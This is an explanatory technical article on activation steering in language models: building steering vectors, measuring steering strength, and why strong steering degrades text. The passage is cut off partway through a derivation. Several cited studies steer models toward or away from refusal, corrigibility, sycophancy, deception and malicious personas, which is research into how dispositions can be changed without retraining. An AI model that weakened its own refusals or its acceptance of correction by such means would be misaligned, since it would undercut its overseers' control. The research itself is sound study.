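# Activation steering of language models: intervention strength, intervention point and the trade-offs

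## What is activation steering, and how is its strength measured?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The user finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as cheerfulness or a readiness to refuse requests, and adds a vector in that direction as the model produces text. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same, so the model's original behaviour returns when the user stops adding the vector. Steering differs from prompting, which changes only the input text, and from fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Researchers use steering to control behaviour and to test ideas about how models represent concepts.

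Steering a model requires choosing how strongly to intervene and where. A weak intervention has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the text incoherent. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) multiplied a vector for talking about weddings by 100, and GPT-2-XL (an OpenAI model from 2019) produced "I don't know what i n the being of it." Most useful settings lie between these extremes. Finding them is hard, partly because the number that sets the strength means different things in different studies.

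### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes only the token and gains information as it passes through the model's layers. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many steering studies. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component (the MLP), which processes each token separately. Each component computes an update, which the model adds to the vector. The running total for each token is called the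 residual stream, and the vector at any point in the network is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Steering relies on this additive design. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum through every later layer unless one of them cancels it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the scores that a steered model assigns to candidate tokens into two parts. One part comes from the added vector itself, which the running sum carries to the output, and the other comes from all the changes that the vector causes in later layers.

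Those layers also rescale each activation to a standard size before processing it, so they receive mostly its direction. Adding a steering vector of a given size changes the direction of a small activation much more than that of a large one.

### From a pair of words to a steering vector

Turner and colleagues built their vectors from two short prompts that differ in the trait of interest, a method they named Activation Addition. For affection, they recorded the model's activations at a chosen layer for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. If one prompt had more tokens, they padded the shorter one with spaces. This gives one vector for each token position. They multiplied these vectors by a coefficient and added them to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token. Given the prompt "I hate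 you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The subtraction matters because the activations for "Love" encode more than affection, including features common to any short prompt. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" removes much of what the two prompts share. Without this subtraction, adding the activations for "Love" at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3 left GPT-2-XL as insulting as before.

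The method needs no training and no labelled data beyond the pair, and Turner and colleagues found most of their pairs within minutes. But using only one pair makes the vector's effect harder to predict. "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than affection, and the vector includes those other differences too. Some vectors that worked on GPT-2-XL, including "Anger" minus "Calm", failed when the same team tried them on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

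The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. One question on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and offers two answers: (A) consent and (B) refuse. The researchers feed in the question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and record the activation at the letter. Since the question is identical both times, the difference between the two activations reflects only the answer. They then take the mean of these differences:

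v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. This vector is a difference of means, and the method, called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), has become standard. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Activation Addition changes only the first few tokens. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13, Llama 2 7B Chat called a dessert-only diet a great idea when the multiplier was 2 and advised against it when the multiplier was −2.

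### The update and its four choices

Both methods apply the same formula:

h′ = h + αv

Activation steering adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv. A negative α pushes the behaviour the other way, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged. The user has to choose the direction v, the strength α, the layer, and the component and tokens within that layer that receive the addition. Most studies add to the residual stream, though some steer individual attention heads, the small parallel units that make up an attention component.

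*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for items on which the model's responses derailed and for all other items, scaled to length 1. It is multiplied by α, which varies in size and sign, and added to the residual stream at layer 40 at every token position. The model always picks the most probable token, so any difference between two outputs must come from α. A run at α = 0 serves as the control.

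Layer 13 can be near the middle of one model and close to the end of another, so layers are easier to compare across models by fractional depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. With layers numbered from 0, layer 13 of a 32-layer model has a fractional depth of 13/31, or about 0.42.

### Why the coefficient alone is a poor measure

The coefficient α does not determine the size of the push on its own, because the size also depends on the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With α = 2, the push has length 2 if v has length 1, and length 16 if v has length 8.

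The length of the push does not fully measure its strength either, because the same push is a larger fraction of a short activation than of a long one. Activations grow as they pass through the network, because each layer adds to the total. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth with depth in every model tested, at rates that differ even between models of the same family. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same growth in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and uses it to explain why identical coefficients have different effects at different layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model that *Look Before You Steer* (2026) examines, the typical activation length rises abruptly from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A push of length 15 would be a fifth of the activation at layer 22 and about a twelfth at layer 24.

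The gap can be even wider between model families. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Each feature has its own direction, which can be added like any other steering vector. Coefficients of 8 to 14 were enough for a Llama model, while a Gemma model needed 200 to 1,200. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the feature vectors in the two autoencoders. This is a little odd, because its formula divides each vector by its length before adding it. A difference in the size of the activations seems at least as likely. Under either explanation, the larger coefficients are not evidence that the Gemma model is harder to steer.

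Comparing raw coefficients across models can lead to false conclusions. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered concepts such as "Paris" in the Qwen3 models. With a raw coefficient and a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily from the model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion, as if the ability emerged with scale. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size, so the models were steered at different relative strengths. The researchers then set the strength relative to the activation and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The estimated slope was now 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which shows no clear trend, though a moderate rise remains possible. With a stricter measure of the effect,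 even raw coefficients showed no significant trend, so the units were not the only reason for the apparent growth.

### Relative strength

The remedy is to divide the length of the push by the length of the activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes this relative strength as η (eta):

η = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of h)

The typical length is an average over unsteered activations at the given layer. Some studies instead use the length of each token's own activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this, sweeping the relative strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The choice should matter little in most layers, because activation lengths within a layer vary little. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. From the fourth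 layer onward, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in its four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight it checked.

An invented example shows what η means geometrically. Suppose a typical activation has length 40, the steering vector has length 8, and α is 2. The added vector then has length 16, and η is 16/40, or 0.4. Suppose also that the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, which is a fair approximation for two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. The new activation then has length √(40² + 16²), about 43, and has turned by arctan(0.4), about 22 degrees. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table. The last column shows how much of the original activation is left after the next layer rescales the result to its old length.

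| Relative strength η | Turn | New length (from 40) | Original part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 40.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 11° | 40.8 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 22° | 43.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 45° | 56.6 | 71% |
| 10 | 84° | 402 | 10% |

In practice, a push is seldom exactly perpendicular to the activation. If the activation already points partly along v, a positive push lengthens it more and turns it less than a perpendicular push would. If the two were perfectly aligned, the activation in the example would grow from 40 to 56 without turning.

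Pushes as large as the one in the bottom row have worked in practice. In an early calculation of this kind, Turner and colleagues examined their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, which worked on GPT-2-XL at a coefficient of 10. The push was nearly ten times as long as the activation, and they estimated that about 90% of the resulting activation came from the vector. The model still wrote readable, angry text. It helps that Activation Addition changes only the first few positions, so later tokens keep their own activations. A value of η is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens receive the push.

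An equal η also doesn't guarantee an equal effect. *Look Before You Steer* multiplies its coefficients by the activation length, so its pushes were the same relative size at layers 22 and 24, yet steering broke down completely at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the absolute force, which was about 2.5 times greater there, but since the relative size was the same, something else about the late layer must have played a part. Raj, who reports η throughout, also finds that each model still needs its own search for good settings. Relative strength makes doses comparable, but the effect of a given dose still has to be measured.

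### Other scales

Some researchers prefer to measure strength in a unit taken from the data. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a Qwen vision-language model toward fear and measures strength in multiples of the difference between the average fearful activation and the average neutral one, so α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two averages. The differences had lengths of 33 to 59, and the activations had lengths of 244 to 391. A push as long as the activation itself would therefore be about seven times the difference in the data, and *FearCaut-Qwen* predicts that it would produce degenerate text.

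This is a good argument against treating η = 1 as a natural unit, but not against reporting η. The two scales are easy to convert. One data-based unit here is an η of about 0.14, within the range of 0.12 to 0.27 that Wu and colleagues measured for their unscaled vectors. A CAA-style vector with a coefficient of 1 probably has about this strength in many models. The data-based unit shows whether a push goes beyond anything the model normally produces, while η shows how large the push is relative to the activation.

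Researchers who steer attention heads have often measured strength in standard deviations, so α = 3 means three times the standard deviation of activations along the chosen direction. With sparse-autoencoder features, researchers often clamp the feature to a fixed value, whatever the input, instead of adding to it. Clamping has no single strength in the sense of the formula above, because the size of the push depends on the feature's current value. If the target is 10, clamping adds 10 at a token where the feature is at 0, but only 3 where it is already at 7. For methods that rotate the activation instead of adding to it, strength is given as an angle.

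### What the studies measure

To say that a setting works, a study needs a score for the behaviour and some check on everything else.

The easiest behaviour score to compute comes from multiple-choice questions. Panickssery and colleagues hold out 50 questions for each behaviour and record the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing that behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the score for corrigibility was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 at −1. Raj uses a close variant, which measures the matching answer's share of the combined probability of the two options. These scores are precise and easy to reproduce, but they cover only a single token.

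For longer answers, most studies use a second language model as the judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a ten-point scale and checked a sample of the ratings by hand. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol rate them from 0 to 4, withholding which model had written each answer and how it had been steered, but did not compare the ratings with human ones. Such ratings can differ greatly from multiple-choice scores. In Llama 2 7B Chat, moving the multiplier of the refusal vector from −1 to +1 raised the multiple-choice score from 0.42 to 0.89, while GPT-4's average rating of the free-form answers barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.62.

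Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency, meaning how natural and well-formed a text is. It is the exponential of cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability a model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

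Studies use perplexity in two ways. One is to run the steered model over ordinary human text and check whether its predictions get worse. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value on sentences about weddings and to only 0.994 on other sentences, which is the pattern a well-targeted vector should produce. Raj runs the same kind of test with 32,768 tokens per model from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. He compares each model only with its own unsteered version, because models split text into tokens differently and their absolute perplexities are not comparable.

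The other way is to have the steered model generate text and a separate, unsteered model score it. Turner and colleagues did this when they steered OPT, an older Meta model, away from toxic language. Toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and the perplexity of the output rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Perplexity is only a proxy for fluency, since dull or repetitive text is also easy to predict.

Researchers usually measure capability, the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour, with a benchmark, most often MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions from each subject, cut the options from four to two, and recorded the average probability of the right answer. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.63, and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a fall from 0.63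 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Raj measures accuracy on MMLU, a science test (ARC-Challenge) and a common-sense test (HellaSwag), and sets in advance a maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of the three. The usable range of a steering vector is the set of strengths that shift the behaviour and stay within such a limit.

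## How does behaviour respond as the strength increases?

A small increase in steering strength usually produces more of the target behaviour, but a much larger one often produces less, at least by the scores that most studies use. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau derive the response mathematically for a model simple enough to solve exactly, then find that real language models mostly behave the same way, though not entirely.

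### A solvable model

The simplified model stores one vector for each context (the text so far) and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has no attention or layers. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training can set the stored vectors freely, because a large network is assumed to be flexible enough to fit almost any training data.

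The data are equally simple. The vocabulary divides into concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has probability a after a context from its own concept and a smaller probability b after any other context. The researchers assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They concede that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of tokens.

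The steering vector is a difference of means between positive contexts, which show the target concept, and negative ones, which do not. Its effect on a token z depends on a single number, which the paper calls the token's log-odds:

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts)

Under the assumptions above, M is positive for every target token, where it equals log(a/b), and zero or negative for every other token. If a target token has a probability of 2% within its concept and 0.2% elsewhere, its M is log 10, or about 2.3.

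### Single tokens: a rise, then a fall

The scores are a linear function of the stored vector. Adding αv to the vector therefore adds α times the difference between the average scores on the positive and negative contexts. In a perfectly trained model, each score is the log of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and softmax cancels such constants. Steering thus adds αM(z) to each token's log-probability. In other words, it multiplies each probability by exp(αM(z)) and then divides by the new total:

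p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Differentiating this gives the rate at which a token gains or loses probability:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average M weights each token by its current probability. As α increases, a token's probability rises while its own M is above the average and falls once it is below. The average keeps rising because probability keeps moving to tokens with a high M, so a token's probability peaks at the strength where the average reaches its own M. The tokens with the highest M never reach that point and rise throughout, while those with the lowest M fall throughout. All other tokens, including most target tokens, rise and then fall. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than those inside it.

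Suppose a model continues "Today I feel" with one of three tokens: "tired" with a probability of 0.6, "happy" with 0.3 or "ecstatic" with 0.1. The user steers toward joy, and the three tokens have M values of 0, 1 and 2. At α = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each result by their total, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. The table shows the same calculation at other strengths.

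| α | "tired" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | Average M | Both joyful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.99 |

"Happy" peaks at an α of about 0.9, where the average M passes 1, and then falls relative to "ecstatic", although both words express joy.

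### The concept as a whole: an S-shaped curve

The last column of the table illustrates the paper's other main result. As the strength α increases, the total probability of the target concept rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 1. Its log-odds grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. This difference is always positive, which is why the probability rises at every strength. The difference also changes with α, so the S-shaped curve can be stretched or lopsided.

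If a concept contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of steering strength according to the paper's limit formula, but returns to the unsteered level according to the accompanying text.

The concept's probability rises smoothly with strength, but the vocabulary narrows. At α = 3 the joyful words have 99% of the probability, and a single word has 86%. The model would then express joy mainly by repeating itself. The researchers therefore suggest that the best strengths are in a middle range, where the target tokens are likely but the probability has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. Because the peaks move with the context, that range also differs between prompts.

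### Tests on eleven models

The eleven test models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The twelve target concepts include joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The researchers built each vector from 500 texts that Gemma 3 12B wrote to express the concept and 500 that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every token of the prompt.

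To test the prediction about single tokens, the researchers tracked the eight tokens that were most probable at a coefficient of 200. Most of these rose, peaked and fell, and a few rose throughout. With steering at middle or late layers, the tokens usually matched the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a token that is among the most probable at 200 has almost certainly risen at some point. The exact mechanism carried over to real models less well than the rise and fall did. The formula predicts that the tokens with the most extreme M will come to dominate, which was true with steering at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers.

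For the concept as a whole, they sampled 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present in them. The curves were mostly S-shaped, and an appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves. The curves were less regular for Llama 2 than for the other models, and the results were messier for lying than for joy.

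In some settings, the text degenerated over a range of strengths because punctuation marks became the most probable tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, the evil score rose, dipped and rose again as the strength increased. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of near misses to reject, most of the early rise disappeared, so the dip was largely due to faulty scoring.

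### Yes-or-no answers

If a model has only two possible answers, the theory becomes simpler still. The gap in M between the two answers is fixed, so each unit of strength adds the same amount to the log-odds, and the probability follows an exact logistic curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach the same curve by another route. They treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner that starts with a prior belief in a concept and updates it on the evidence in the prompt. Steering shifts the prior, and examples in the prompt supply evidence:

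log-odds of the concept = a × strength + b + (a term that grows with the number of examples)

The test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had to answer Yes or No when asked whether it would say a given statement. The target personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Because the effects of the examples and the steering add up, a prompt with many examples needs less steering to make the model adopt the persona. Near the point where the model switches, a slight change in either can flip most of the answers.

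The formula held only over a limited range of coefficients. The main analysis covered coefficients between −3 and 3 for the three malicious personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At larger coefficients, up to 10 in either direction, the share of matching answers gradually returned to 50%, even when the prompt was full of examples. The high correlation is therefore good evidence for the S-shape only over the range where the response rises steadily.

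### Fifty behaviours in one model

The decline at high strength is much clearer when a judge scores longer answers. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours. These covered personality traits such as neuroticism, misaligned conduct such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and points of format such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit its opposite or a neutral response, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They added the resulting difference-of-means vector at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

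Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, to nearly zero at the largest coefficients. For most behaviours, trait scores trended downward between coefficients of 1 and 20, so much of that range was probably beyond the peak. A minority of behaviours, mainly those involving format and style, benefited from stronger steering.

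The paper ranks the kinds of behaviour differently in two comparisons and does not explain why, so their order is unclear. In the sweep over coefficients, stock characters and format cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned conduct peaked lower and faded at lower coefficients. In the comparison of average trait scores, personality traits scored highest at 90.8, followed by misaligned conduct at 71.3 and stock characters at 67.1. Public figures did badly in both, averaging 51.4 in the second.

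Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts that an impersonation needs. The model had those facts, since it scored 89.1 on public figures when simply told whom to play. Their explanation is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and they acknowledge that another layer might work better for these behaviours.

They also varied the number of examples behind each vector. In the case they illustrate, a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose and broke down at higher values. They attribute this to noise from accidental features of the examples, which remain in the average difference with about 10 examples but largely cancel out with 100 or more.

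Part of the effect may come from the scale of the coefficient. The raw difference between the averages shrank as the dataset grew, so the same coefficient produced a weaker intervention unless Bas and Novak rescaled the vectors, which they do not mention. That would move the peak to a higher coefficient even if the direction were no better. It would not explain the improvement they also report in the best achievable score. A sweep over relative strength would separate the effect of scale from that of a better direction.

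Bas and Novak tested whether the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples could predict a vector's performance before such a sweep is run. They found no relationship across the 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05).

Not every behaviour even has a peak. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three patterns across five traits of a model that can call software tools or put questions to the user:

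- Autonomy and deference increased with strength up to a sharp cliff, beyond which the model's behaviour collapsed.
- Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths. At high strengths the model passed through a phase of badly formatted output and settled into a new, stable way of responding.
- Persistence and risk calibration never improved. Stronger steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user but put no other action in its place.

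The third pattern means that a large change in behaviour is not necessarily successful steering. The paper also argues that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its size, because a coefficient of 3 left coherence tolerable with the autonomy vector but ruined it with the deference vector. That comparison is weak support, since the deference vector was 2.7 times as long and the same coefficient therefore gave the model a much larger push.

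### The Eiffel Tower Llama

The best-known demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge constantly or claimed to be it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the effect in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. The feature's vector has length 1 and activations at that layer have a length of roughly 15, so a coefficient of 7.5 gives a relative strength of about 0.5.

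Louapre generated answers to 50 prompts at each coefficient, and GPT-OSS rated them from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Below a coefficient of 5, the steered model was almost indistinguishable from the original. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, and the scores for instruction following and fluency dropped abruptly, with a threshold at about 7 to 9. At higher coefficients, all three scores fell, and the output degenerated into strings such as "E E E E E".

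Louapre used the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero, because a plain average would have favoured no steering. The original model gets nearly full marks for everything except the concept. The best coefficient was 8.5, a relative strength of nearly 0.6. In a larger test of 400 prompts, this setting scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instructions and 0.78 for fluency.

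Those averages make the setting look better than it was. Their harmonic mean is 1.0, but when Louapre calculated the harmonic mean for each answer, the average was only 0.44. An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so more than half of the answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion. Many answers mentioned the tower or were usable, but not both.

The useful range of coefficients in Louapre's experiment was narrow and varied with the prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest natural activation, which would mean coefficients of about 25 to 50 here, but Louapre got gibberish almost every time above 20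 and could not explain the difference. Half the typical activation length is a reasonable place to start a search, but that figure comes from one feature at one layer of one model.

### Why a trait score can fall while the concept is still rising

The theory predicts that the target concept gains probability at every strength, but Louapre's concept score fell at high strength, as did the trait scores of Bas and Novak. One reason is that the judges use a different measure of success from the theory's. Llama splits "Eiffel" into the tokens "E", "iff" and "el", so "E E E E E" is probably the first token of the target word, repeated. In the theory, a single target token that takes nearly all the probability counts as complete success, but a judge looking for the Eiffel Tower finds only a repeated letter.

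Louapre told the judge to ignore grammar and logic, so the low concept score meant that the concept had become unrecognisable, not that the writing was bad. The judge in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* had more lenient instructions, which accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. "Joy joy joy" would pass that test, which helps to explain why the paper's curves kept the S-shape at strengths that would ruin ordinary text.

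Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the two components separately. For each question they prepare one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They use the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to measure the model's preference, and their combined probability to measure what they call utility, the model's tendency to produce a sensible answer of either kind. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-odds of preference rose linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

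A judge who reads the finished text scores preference and utility together. For example, at four increasing strengths, a model's preference for joyful over gloomy answers might be 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99, while its chance of writing a usable answer is 0.98, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05. The share of answers that are both usable and joyful is then 0.49, 0.72, 0.38 and 0.05, which is an inverted U even though the preference keeps rising. The measure of utility is crude, since a steered model that wrote a third, equally good review would lose marks, but separating utility from preference explains the shape of the judged scores.

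A strict judge cannot explain every decline. Bigelow and colleagues measured only the probabilities of Yes and No, without a judge or long answers, and the persona still faded at high strength. Agreement with the persona ended up at 50%, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every statement, since half called for Yes and half for No. This fits with another finding: *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* reports that a strong enough push makes a real transformer's output depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. In the simplified model, the most probable tokens under such a push always belong to the target concept, but in a real transformer the most probable token may be a full stop or a dash. In those cases the concept itself has become less probable, so even a more lenient judge would not find it.

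## Why does strong steering damage the text?

Steering damages text because it moves a model's predictions away from those that training fitted to real writing. Weak steering does little damage, but as the strength increases, the damage grows faster than the benefit. Very strong steering leaves the prompt with almost no influence on the output, and text often breaks down well before that point. The leading explanation is that steering creates activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, so they process them badly. The evidence favours this explanation but does not yet prove it.

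### The cost of a small push

The simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, which gives the S-shaped curve for behaviour, also gives a formula for the damage. Near zero strength, the rise in cross-entropy is approximately

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

M is again a token's log-odds between positive and negative contexts. The variance weights each token by its unsteered probability, and the formula averages this variance over all contexts.

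The loss has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model's loss is already at its minimum before steering. The slope of the loss with respect to α is the average M under the steered model minus the average M in the text it has to predict. Before steering, the model gives every token its true frequency, so the two averages match and the slope is zero. Steering in either direction makes the averages differ and raises the loss.

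In the earlier example, "tired", "happy" and "ecstatic" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and M values of 0, 1 and 2. The average M is 0.5 and the variance is 0.45, so the loss should rise by about 0.225α². The exact rise is log(Σ p(z) exp(αM(z))) − α × (average M). At α = 1 this is log(2.15) − 0.5, or about 0.27, which raises perplexity by 31%.

| α | Change in probability of joyful tokens | Exact rise in cross-entropy | Estimate from 0.225α² |
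|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.23 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | +0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | +0.53 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 3 | +0.59 | 2.35 | 2.03 |

Raising α from 0.1 to 1 increases the gain in joyful words about tenfold and the damage to the text more than 100-fold. Beyond α = 1, the gains shrink while the damage keeps growing. This is why mild steering that seems harmless can appear to ruin the text when made slightly stronger.

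Real models behaved similarly near zero. The researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and found the U-shape in every model they tested.

The paper concludes that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", but its theorem covers only a perfectly trained model predicting text from its training distribution. On other text, the slope at zero strength need not be zero. If the text in the example were more cheerful than the model expected, with an average M of 0.9, the slope would be 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and a small push toward joy would improve the predictions. The wedding vector of Turner and colleagues had a similar effect when it lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings.

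Cross-entropy can also change without changing a task score. A multiple-choice score usually depends only on which option gets the highest probability, and many changes in probability leave the options in the same order. The researchers did observe that steering toward evil lowered MMLU scores, but the theorem does not imply this.

### Why the loss levels off at very large strengths

In the simplified model, the loss rises without limit as the steering strength α grows. The steered average of M approaches its maximum, which is 2 in the example, so the slope of the loss approaches 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per unit of strength. Real transformers rescale their activations, so their loss levels off instead.

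Suppose the user adds αv to an activation h at some layer. Each later layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing an update, so the updates cannot grow without limit, however large α becomes. The final sum is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α), the total of the later updates, stays bounded. A large enough α makes αv much longer than everything else in the sum. If h and the later updates had a combined length of at most 200, for instance, a push of length 2,000 would be at least ten times as long. The model then rescales the sum once more before converting it into token scores. That step removes the length of αv and leaves its direction, so the scores depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt.

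The model now assigns the same next-token probabilities at every step. If it always picks the most probable token, it repeats that token indefinitely. If it samples, it keeps drawing from the same few tokens. Its loss on ordinary text settles at a constant because it makes the same prediction at every position. A flat loss curve at high strength is therefore a sign that the prompt no longer affects the output and the text is ruined.

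The result assumes that every token position receives the push, so it does not apply to Activation Addition, which changes only the first few.

Repetition can also lower perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, and so make damaged text look fluent. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in strength raised the perplexity of GPT-2's output from 29.8 to 52.1. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, the same increase lowered it from 60.5 to 19.6, because the model had begun to produce strings such as "contentment contentment". Such a model can still have a high loss on human writing, since it is very bad at predicting anything other than the word it repeats.

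The large-strength limit cannot explain all the damage. In Louapre's experiments, scores for fluency and instruction following dropped at relative strengths of about 0.5 to 0.6. At those strengths the added vector was still shorter than the original activation, so the prompt should still have had plenty of influence.

### Separating preference from utility

The measures of preference and utility from Xu and colleagues cover this intermediate range. Let A₊ and A₋ be the two prepared answers to a question q, one for the concept and one for its opposite. Xu and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer is the product of a shared chance of answering sensibly and a chance of leaning one way or the other. The shared part cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which gives

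preference log-odds = log [P(A₊ | q) / P(A₋ | q)]

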